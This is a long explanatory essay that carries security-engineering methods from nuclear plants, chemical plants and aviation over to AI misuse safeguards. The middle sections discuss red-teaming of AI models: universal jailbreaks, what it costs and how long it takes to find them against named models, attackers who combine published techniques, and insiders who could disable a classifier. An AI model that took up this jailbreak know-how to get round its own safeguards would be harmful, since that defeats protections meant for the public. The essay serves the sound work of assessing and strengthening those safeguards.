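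3. Adjust for policy. Caution usually makes the assumed attacker stronger, while weighing costs against benefits may make the attacker weaker.
4. Tailor the description to the site, for example to its location.
5. Consult the other agencies and those affected, then settle the text.

The state takes primary responsibility for any attacker stronger than the one described. Congress ordered a revision of the American rule in 2005, and the new version, issued in 2007, assumed that attackers could form several teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The 2007 version also covered attacks by water and over the internet, but not from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. Because a power company cannot shoot down an airliner, the NRC left defence against aircraft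 to the military and to aviation security.

Part of the description of the attackers is secret. The public text in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, describes a well-trained force that may use violence, stealth or deception. It does not give the number of attackers, since anyone who knew how many a site had prepared for could bring more. Britain has disclosed even less. In Hansard (2002), a minister called the threat assessment classified and said only that the security regulator made sure sites could meet it.

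The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an event changes the assessment. For faster changes, it recommends agreeing in advance on extra security measures that operators apply when the government raises the threat level.

Once the operator has the description, it writes attack scenarios, each giving a route, the time needed to get past each obstacle and the chance of detection. Suppose an intruder needs eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the pumps, and guards need five minutes to respond. If an alarm sounds when the intruder is at the fence, the guards reach the pumps with three minutes to spare. If it sounds four minutes later, they arrive a minute too late. The operator still uses probabilities, but only for what happens once an attack has begun.

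### Mock attacks

The NRC has tested American plants with mock attacks since 1991. Its inspectors choose a target set, a group of components whose loss could lead to a serious release. They write the scenario, and a trained team tries to reach the target, using blank ammunition and laser equipment that records hits. Advisers from the military's special operations command help oversee the team. The defence counts as "ineffective" if the attackers reach every component in the set.

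These exercises reveal problems that inspectors cannot find by reviewing documents. In early 2026, NRC staff reported that the number of weaknesses had fallen over the years, but that inspectors still found deficiencies at plants that had been through several earlier exercises. The staff also listed three protections against conflicts of interest: an independent attacking team, standard equipment, and scenarios written by the NRC with little input from the plant. The attacking teams were already less than fully independent, because industry organisations managed them, subject to NRC oversight.

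*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to stop leading the exercises by 2028. Staff had recommended keeping two exercises, but under the approved plan they will observe one run by the plant. The NRC will still choose the target, but it will no longer label the outcome effective or ineffective. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that plants know their own buildings better and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win.

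In Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the new exercises to professional wrestling. The NRC replied that focusing on training would greatly reduce concerns about conflicts of interest. An outside reviewer needs a verdict, though Groom may be right that people learn more without one. A plant that designs its own test may also avoid its weakest point without meaning to.

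NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June 2026, would also change what the guards have to prevent. It would let a plant show by analysis that the defined attacker could not cause a release above a set radiation dose. If this held without any action by guards or operators, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rules for reactors and would need fewer guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the dose limit would tolerate releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island, and that some plants could replace their armed guards with local police. The objection to the limit concerns how much harm to tolerate, and does not undermine the idea of giving more credit to a barrier that works without guards having to defeat the attackers.

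### Accidents that an intruder could cause

Chemical engineers apply the same idea to cyberattacks. Plants already keep a process hazard analysis (PHA), which lists possible accidents with their causes and safeguards. In a Security PHA Review, engineers go through that list again with an intruder in mind. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes the steps.

1. Take one accident scenario and ask whether someone in control of the plant's computers could cause it. If not, go to the next scenario.
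2. Ask whether the same person could disable every safeguard. If even one is out of reach, go to the next scenario.
3. If the intruder could do both, look up how severe the accident would be.
4. Set a security level for the computers that matches the severity, or add a safeguard that the intruder cannot reach.

The fourth step includes an alternative from Edward Marszal in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*. Marszal, who helped develop the method, treats anything that depends on a microprocessor as hackable. A relief valve is not hackable, because pressure in the vessel pushes it open against a spring.

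Applied to the petrol tank, the review gives a very different answer from layer-of-protection analysis.

| | Chance of failure in an accident | Can an intruder defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | 0.1 a year | Yes, by sending a false reading |
| Alarm with its own sensor | 0.1 | Yes, by silencing it |
| Automatic trip | 0.01 | Yes, by reprogramming its controller |

The tank overflows by accident about once in 10,000 years, but an intruder who controls all three devices can make it overflow at will. The alarm's separate sensor, which mattered in the earlier calculation, doesn't help if the intruder can silence the alarm. A float that mechanically closes the inlet valve would prevent the overflow even if the intruder controlled every computer.

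One weakness of the review is that it ends as soon as the engineer finds a safeguard that an intruder cannot hack, even if that safeguard is unreliable. A relief valve passes, for example, even if workers often leave its isolation valve shut. An intruder could also open several inlets at once and raise the pressure faster than the relief valve can release it. The engineer still has to check that the mechanical safeguard works and is large enough to handle a deliberate attack.

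### Security levels

When a plant cannot add a mechanical safeguard, it can make its computers harder to break into. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines levels of this protection by the kind of attacker each should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
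| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

A security level describes an attacker and, unlike a safety integrity level, gives no failure rate. Marszal says his review makes choosing the two kinds of level similar, because the plant starts from the consequence in both cases. But the consequence shows only how much damage an attack could do, so a plant that could poison a town may need security level 4 even if nobody has ever threatened it.

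IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, has required a security risk assessment of automatic safety systems since its 2016 edition. The assessment must describe the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood. Plants can describe the threats and consequences, but nobody can estimate the likelihood reliably. Kenexis, the consultancy that Marszal runs, presents his method as a practical way to meet the requirement. Kenexis has an obvious interest in doing so, but ISA also told engineers, in a 2017 technical report, to look for scenarios in which the cause and every control barrier are hackable.

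### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders reached the automatic safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They had moved from the company's office network to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they installed malicious software, later named Triton, that could change what the controllers did. An error in the attack apparently made some controllers detect a fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the software. In 2020 the American government imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute that it linked to the attack.

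Safety engineers had long treated safety controllers as the last line of defence when the ordinary control system failed. An intruder who controlled both systems could have created a dangerous condition and prevented the shutdown that should have followed. Each of the plant's controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming and that no software could override, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

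### Layers of aviation security

After the September 2001 attacks, governments added many layers to aviation security. Officials check passengers' names before travel, and screeners search passengers and their bags. Armed marshals fly on some routes, and a reinforced door protects the cockpit.

Attackers changed their methods as the checks changed. In December 2001 a man boarded a plane with explosives in his shoes, and screeners began to inspect shoes. In 2006 plotters in Britain planned to use liquid explosives, and governments restricted liquids. In 2009 a man hid explosives in his underwear, and airports bought body scanners. The following year, attackers hid bombs in printer cartridges and sent them as air cargo, which bypassed passenger screening. An intelligence tip led officials to the parcels.

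A security layer that looks for a particular object works best against attackers who still use that object, but it can fail even against them. In 2015, undercover government testers reportedly got banned items past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Also in 2015, Brian Jackson and Tom LaTourrette of the American research institute RAND studied how well aviation's security layers protect against attackers who adapt. They argued that the value of a layer depends on how it works with the others, so an assessor cannot judge each one separately.

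Some layers of protection do not depend on recognising the attacker's method. Screening failed to stop the men who carried explosives onto aircraft in 2001 and 2009, but passengers and crew overpowered them. A reinforced cockpit door keeps out a hijacker whatever weapon he carries. This makes it much harder to use an aircraft as a missile, as the hijackers did in September 2001, though the door does not stop a bomb.

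The door also depends on the attacker being outside the cockpit. On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out. The crew could normally open the door with an emergency code, but the door's designers had let the person inside override the code in case a hijacker forced someone to reveal it. The captain could not get back in, and the co-pilot deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

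A second pilot is a safeguard against the failure of the first, and the door disabled it. European regulators responded by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, and later let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. The IAEA's guide advises governments to consider this kind of attacker, an insider with authorised access who may act alone or with outsiders. For the hosted model, an insider could be an engineer who can switch off the classifier or a reviewer who can approve a false laboratory.

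### A defined attacker for the hosted model

An AI company can apply the design basis threat most directly to protecting its model's files from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources behind a single operation.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with general security skills | Days | Up to $1,000 |
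| 2 | One such person with equipment already in place | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 people with a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 people in a state's top-priority operation | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues paired each tier with a set of defences, and judged that companies could not at the time defend against the top tier without help from national security agencies. These budgets predate models like Astra, which can find unknown software flaws by itself. One person with such a model might now do work that took several professionals in 2024, so a company should recheck what each tier can do whenever stronger models become available.

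Attackers who use an ordinary account require a different description, because they need scientific training more than hacking skills. The IAEA guide includes a blank form for a design basis threat, and some of the form's headings suit the hosted model. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| Heading | Nuclear site | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A number of attackers | Two people |
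| Funding | Low or high | $50,000 |
| Inside help | Passive or active | An employee who describes the classifier but does not change it |
| Skills | Such as breaching with explosives | University training in a relevant science |
| Tools | Such as power tools | Published jailbreaks, and an open model that rewrites prompts |
| Access | By road, air or water, for example | 20 accounts for six months |

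A company that wrote down this description of an attacker would have to test its safeguards against two trained people who have six months. It could no longer choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results. The description would not show how likely a stronger attacker is, so the company would still need to say who deals with one.

In nuclear security the government answers that question, but AI companies have mostly set their own limits. In 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aimed to protect model files from criminal groups and terrorists, but not from state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A company can reasonably admit that it cannot stop a determined state. But the government takes over where a nuclear operator's responsibility ends, whereas Anthropic's exclusion did not oblige any agency to step in.

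An AI company also could not wait 12 to 18 months to review its description, because a jailbreak can spread in a day. The IAEA's system of threat levels would suit the company better. It could decide in advance that when a new jailbreak starts to circulate, it will tighten the classifier and suspend looser limits until it has a fix.

### Safeguards that cannot be talked round

An analyst can apply the Security PHA Review to the hosted model by asking what a well-worded request could defeat, instead of what could be hacked. When someone with an ordinary account asks for dangerous help, the refusals, the classifier and the later monitoring all depend on how the request is worded. The right wording could defeat all three, so the review would call for a safeguard that does not depend on wording.

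One candidate is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because no prompt can retrieve something the model never learned. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered one but performed about as well on unrelated tests. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

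However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. An attacker who already has the documents, or a model that can search the web, can therefore get around part of the protection. In 2025, Anthropic reported a smaller effect from its own filter, which cut a model's score above guessing by about a third on a test of dangerous knowledge. Both results come from tests of knowledge, and neither shows whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the ordinary science it was still trained on.

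Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has an advantage over adding another classifier when attackers keep trying. Suppose the company removes the knowledge, and there is a 10% chance that enough remains to be useful. The risk then falls by 90% however many times each attacker tries, whereas a second classifier that stops 90% of individual attempts helps less as the number of attempts grows. But the company would have to estimate that 10% by judgement, because it cannot train the model thousands of times and count how often removal fails.

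The main drawback is that legitimate users, such as vaccine laboratories, may need the knowledge that the company removed. The company could train a second model for approved laboratories only, much as Anthropic limits access to Mythos. Ordinary users would then have no chance to persuade the model to help them, but an impostor could still deceive the vetting staff, and a thief could steal the model's files. These two attacks are separate lines on the bowtie, and each needs its own defined attacker.

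Suppliers can also screen orders for physical materials, and their decision doesn't depend on what an attacker types to the model. But much of this screening is software too. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the programs that DNA suppliers use to check orders. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. Screening is valuable because it gives an attacker a separate obstacle, but it is more like a second classifier run by another company than a relief valve.

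## Measuring an AI safeguard by the effort needed to defeat it

Someone who can try a thousand times will probably get past an AI safeguard eventually, so a company cannot rely on the safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) alone. The company can also measure how much work getting past the safeguard takes. Many people who would spend a month on a harmful project would not spend a year on it. A safeguard that adds eleven months of work will stop them, even if they could eventually get past it.

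Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, build a whole argument on this idea in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore can't use an inability argument, which would claim that the assistant isn't capable enough to be dangerous. It has to show instead that the safeguarded assistant adds less expected harm than a threshold, T, which it derives from the risk levels in its own safety policy. The harm could be measured in deaths or financial damage per year.

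### What the testers do

The imagined assistant has much the same safeguards as the hosted model. Its developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and its classifiers every day against the jailbreaks it knows about. The attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. As with a design basis threat, the developer fixes this description of the attacker before testing.

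1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the attacker's project. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test.
2. Paid testers try to get useful answers, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. The developer plots how many requests each tester has got answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.
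4. It adds time for account bans. The main test does not actually lock testers out, because they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester would have been banned.
5. It combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

The developer needs the whole curve because of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. A tester who finds one spends most of the effort at the start and then gets the remaining answers with almost no extra work. Daily retraining is supposed to prevent this. In the test, the developer retrains after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, because experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day.

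The procedure follows the five-step plan in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. A developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and argues that all of this is sufficient.

### From effort to expected harm

The next stage is an uplift model, which estimates how much expected harm the assistant adds. The testers supply only one of the model's inputs.

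| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Harm done by a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How many people would spend time t on an attempt | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
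| Q | Requests a person makes per day to the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Testers |

The developer averages the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt, then multiplies by a and D to get the expected harm per year. It does this for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without it, and the difference between the two results is the uplift.

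The safeguards enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_post is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant. A person who needs r answers takes r/Q days to get them from the unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same person needs E(r) more days to reach the same chance of success.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack with the hosted model's help, and they must spend three months evading safeguards for every month of useful work. They would then need four months to do what they could do in one month with the same model unprotected.

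| Time before giving up | Share of people | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 months | 30% | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 16 months | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.01% | 0.86% | 0.13% |
| Attacks a year | | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.013 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.085 attacks a year, or about one every 12 years. With them it adds 0.012, or about one every 83 years. If each attack would kill 1,000 people, the safeguarded model adds 12 expected deaths a year, and the company compares that figure with T. Although it is still possible to get answers, the safeguards remove 86% of the added risk because most people give up before they have enough.

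### The time after a breach

A measurement made before release can quickly go out of date, because far more people look for jailbreaks once the assistant is on sale. Clymer and colleagues therefore commit their developer to three policies. The developer does not release an assistant whose estimated harm is above T. It keeps testing after release, and the testers may search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. When the estimate is rising toward T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

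Clymer and colleagues test whether a month is fast enough by simulating many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their worked case, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold T, because a novice needs a long time to finish the project even with the model's full help. A response within a month therefore keeps the risk below T.

But the month begins when the developer identifies the danger. On these figures, the developer has about two months to notice the breach. If the developer took ten weeks to notice and then used its full month, the risk would have passed T. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. If the jailbreak attracted new attackers, the risk would reach T sooner.

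The argument works only for harms that take weeks of effort. Clymer and colleagues say the argument would be hard to justify where a few answers are enough to do serious damage, and they leave that problem open. The argument could therefore exclude some cyberattacks, since a criminal may need only one working exploit.

### Assumptions that carry the most weight

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make each one cautious. The most important is probably that the assistant affects risk only by saving the attacker time. A real assistant might also suggest a deadlier plan. If the hosted model doubled the death toll of an attack, it would add 25 expected deaths a year instead of 12, with no change in the testers' results. The assistant might also encourage people who would never have tried otherwise,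 violating the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed.

The safety case also claims that the assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one route to harm. This claim is based on expert judgement of capability test results. The two trained attackers with $50,000 from the last section are not novices on this definition, so the company would need a separate argument for them.

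### Hours of expert work

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute look for a universal jailbreak and record how long they take to find one that works reliably. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares these times for two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Clymer's co-author Davies (2025), adds comparisons between topics and between developers.

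| What the Institute compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful topics and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is large, but it comes from two systems and one heavily defended topic, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Stronger safeguards came from companies' spending on them, particularly on extra classifiers and training.

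These times cannot be used directly as E(r) in the uplift model, because they cover only the first success. Suppose a novice needs 20 times as long as the expert, or about 140 hours, which is roughly a month of full-time work. If the company never fixed the jailbreak or banned the account, someone willing to spend four months would then have three months of unrestricted help. To make each month of useful work require three months of evasion, as in the example, the company has to keep finding and closing the jailbreaks that people use.

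Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric", and effort can also be measured in money. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models, described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

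| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | More than $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower limits for this search only. Someone with a better method might succeed for less, and FAR.AI says that passing its standard does not make a model secure. The failures are more informative, because they show that anyone who can combine known techniques could have gotten answers to whole categories of dangerous requests for less than $300.

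### What developers report

Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's jailbreak tests does not show how long an attacker would need to defeat its safeguards. The failures could be scattered, so that the attacker might have to start again for every request, or they could all come from one jailbreak that works every time and can be used for any request. A refusal rate also cannot be compared with FAR.AI's figures in dollars or the Institute's figures in hours.

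*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge or compare how effective developers' safeguards are. It recommends that, for each major way they offer a model, companies use shared benchmarks and report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how the model performs once they have, and how often it blocks harmless prompts.

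The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the practices of the leading developers in this industry body. They test safeguards individually to find weaknesses and together to see how the whole system behaves, using their own staff, outside testers and bounties. Many give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the resulting estimate of the effort needed is cautious.

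Turning the results into a risk estimate is less common. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore this, using measurements of evasion effort and expert estimates of who the attackers are and how much time they would spend. Some have also begun to document the whole argument. The Forum's example is Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4, which explains why the company considered the residual risk low enough and what it must do to keep it low. The Forum doesn't say how many of its members make such estimates or document their arguments.

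### Estimating harm from cyber misuse

Other researchers start from the harm and work back to what attackers can do. In the study of cyberattacks described earlier, Murray's collaborators asked experts about individual steps. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that experts would do better if asked directly about the final outcome. That would avoid multiplying many uncertain answers, but it would not show which step a safeguard is supposed to make harder.

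*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines both kinds of question. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The study breaks the risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, and uses past cases and a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. The survey respondents' median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available.

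That estimate of the hazard assumes attackers already have the capability. A developer could combine it with evasion tests by estimating what share of those attackers would persist long enough to get the capability from a safeguarded model. The developer would still have to rely on expert judgement for both the share and the damage.

### Could the testers miss what attackers find?

Professional testers may be less skilled or less motivated than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues reply that the attackers in their case are novices, so the testers only need to be better than novices on average. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of the testers owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to pass.

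This is a good reply about individuals, but the public can far outnumber the testers. Suppose 20 testers and 1,000 curious users each have a 1 in 500 chance per month of finding a universal jailbreak. In a given month, there is a 4% chance that at least one tester finds one and an 86% chance that at least one user does. If a user then publishes it, a novice can copy within minutes a jailbreak that took an expert hours to find. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert time may become a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

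Clymer and colleagues expect the required effort to fall in this way, so their testers keep searching after release. This reply is convincing for jailbreaks that people post or sell openly, but weaker for those a small group keeps to itself, because the testers might not find them in the two months the worked case allows. Davies, too, expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

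### When the guesses outweigh the tests

The uplift model has the same weakness as the layer calculation, because its result depends on guesses as well as tests. In the hosted model's example, losing the safeguards completely would raise the added risk about sevenfold, while increasing the guessed number of attempts from 10 to 100 a year would raise it tenfold.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that developers should treat a safety case with caution if it is highly sensitive to the model's details. Developers can choose pessimistic inputs, but estimates that are too pessimistic may raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

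Like the layer calculation, the model is more dependable for comparing safeguards than for estimating the total risk. A wrong guess about how long people persist affects the comparison less. If 20% of people rather than 10% kept going for 16 months, and 50% rather than 60% stopped after one month, the added risk would rise from 0.012 to 0.021 attacks a year, but the safeguards would still remove 84% of it, compared with 86%.

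The choice of baseline can also change the result. FAR.AI points out that attackers can switch to another model if one refuses them. Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. Attackers could get the same help without the hosted model, so its uplift would be close to zero even if its own safeguards were useless. Two careless companies could each pass the test by citing the other's model. An assessor can prevent this by requiring each company to measure its model's uplift against a world with no similar AI model.

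## Keeping barriers working over time

A barrier's test result slowly goes out of date as valves seize, people change jobs and attackers publish new jailbreaks. This is why Bridges and colleagues give a layer credit only while the site maintains and tests it. A site can no longer use the published probability of failure on demand (PFD) if its own tests give a worse one. The oil industry calls this upkeep barrier management, and two sites that neglected it suffered disasters in 2005.

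### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a missing padlock

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The tank could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room and fed three alarms. An independent switch higher up was meant to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm if the tank became too full.

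HSE and the Environment Agency, which together regulate such sites as the Competent Authority, investigated. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* gives the times.

- 18:50. The delivery starts.
- 03:05. The gauge sticks. The screen shows a steady level while the tank goes on filling, and none of the three alarms sounds, because all of them rely on the gauge.
- 05:37. The tank is full, but the switch has not worked. Petrol pours out of vents in the roof and forms a cloud of vapour that spreads until it is about 360 metres across.
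- 06:01. Tanker drivers and passers-by have noticed the cloud and told the staff. Somebody presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump. The cloud explodes almost immediately, probably because of a spark from the pump.

More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The walls around the tanks leaked too, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater.

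Both protections against overfilling had been in poor condition for months. The gauge had stuck 14 times since a service in August. Most of those failures did no harm because somebody noticed in time. Staff freed the gauge, did not always record the fault, and never found out why it kept happening. It stuck 14 times in about 100 days, or roughly 50 times a year. The earlier calculation for a petrol tank assumed once in ten years, which would have been too low by a factor of about 500 for this gauge.

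Technicians tested the switch at Buncefield by moving a lever, which then had to be padlocked in the working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the contractor's staff left the padlock off because they thought it was there to stop tampering. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in a position that disabled the switch after a test, or drop into it later. The formula for a barrier's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that technicians leave the barrier working after a proof test, so it doesn't account for this kind of failure.

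Outside auditors had checked the depot's system for managing tank filling, but their audits prevented none of this. The Competent Authority also found that the depot was handling more fuel than before, that control-room staff had little influence over the flow in two of its three pipelines, and that keeping the fuel moving had become the main priority. Courts convicted five companies, which paid almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

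### Texas City: starting up with known faults

Nine months earlier, on 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. They pumped liquid into a distillation tower about 50 metres tall, where the level should have stayed near 2 metres. For several hours they let almost none out, and the liquid rose nearly to the top.

| Protection | Condition that morning |
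|---|---|
| Level indicator | Showed less than 3 metres, and falling, when the true level was about 48 metres |
| First high-level alarm | Sounded, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point during start-ups |
| Second high-level alarm | Did not sound |
| Sight glass for checking the level by eye | Too dirty to read |
| Alarm on the drum that caught any overflow | Did not sound |

When the tower's relief valves opened, liquid rushed into the drum and shot out of the top, which vented to the open air. *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, an investigation summary by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), compares the release to a geyser. The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. All the deaths occurred in or around work trailers, the nearest 37 metres from the drum, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*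 (2005).

CSB investigators concluded that nobody should have started the unit, because the level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already faulty. Technicians had not finished checking the instruments when the start-up began. The CSB eventually blamed failings at every level of BP.

The two accidents call for different remedies. Nobody at Buncefield knew that the switch was not working, so better testing might have prevented the accident. At Texas City, a rule against starting a unit with faulty level instruments would have helped more than extra testing.

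### A standard and an owner for each barrier

Norway's offshore regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), set out a routine for avoiding both kinds of failure in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017). The document explains what existing regulations require and adds no legal requirements of its own.

The company starts from the conditions at its own site, works out what could go wrong there, and decides which barriers it needs. It then writes a performance standard with verifiable requirements for each barrier. PSA says the standard must cover who does what with which equipment. In an example about intruders, cameras must be able to pick out a person moving at a given speed at night or in fog, and guards must check each alarm and, if necessary, call the police within two minutes. The standard also covers how often the barrier must be available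 and how well it must work in conditions slightly different from those the designers expected. PSA wants companies to record the conditions in which a barrier will not work at all, such as weather too rough to launch a rescue boat.

PSA does not require numerical measures for everything. A company can easily count who attended a course, but it also needs to know whether they learned the job.

Each barrier also needs an owner responsible for all of it. PSA warns against making one department responsible for a valve, another for its instruments and a third for the pipeline, because each can do its own job properly while nobody checks that the barrier works. Responsibility for the Buncefield switch was similarly split among a supplier, a contractor and the depot. The supplier knew what the padlock was for, and the contractor and the depot needed that information too.

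Technicians can test equipment, but testing how people respond requires drills. PSA also recommends treating every real alarm as a test, by recording whether the response met the standard.

### Indicators, and the near misses nobody reports

Managers cannot read every test report, so they need a few figures that show when barriers are getting worse. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) recommends two kinds for each important control. A leading indicator is based on routine checks of whether people are doing the work that keeps the control effective. A lagging indicator counts the times the control failed to achieve its intended result, even if nobody was harmed.

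HSE works through an example of a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks caused by failed hoses, valves, tanks or instruments. The leading indicators include the percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when tested and the percentage of repairs completed on time. HSE considered the percentage of inspections carried out on schedule, which many companies track, but rejected it because inspection results are a better measure of safety than whether inspections happen on time.

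Even the better indicator could have missed the fault in the Buncefield switch, because the switch might have passed each test and then stopped working when the technician let go of the lever. To catch that, a second person would have had to check the switch after the test. The gauge's problem was easier to detect, because a count of its failures would have shown that it was unreliable.

HSE wants senior managers, rather than the person who does the work, to decide how far an indicator may slip before they step in. It also suggests comparing leading and lagging indicators. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is good, the company is probably measuring something that matters little. If the reverse is true, the control itself probably does not work.

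Lagging indicators depend on people reporting what they find. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever events reach the last or second-last layer of protection, so each time the Buncefield gauge stuck during a delivery may have been one. They estimate that companies report about two near misses per loss, where they expect 20 to 100. That estimate rests on their own papers from 2000, 2008 and 2012 and may not describe companies today, but their reason for caring about near misses does not depend on the exact number. Some sites leave out faults that staff found and fixed before anything happened, which makes their equipment seem more reliable than it is.

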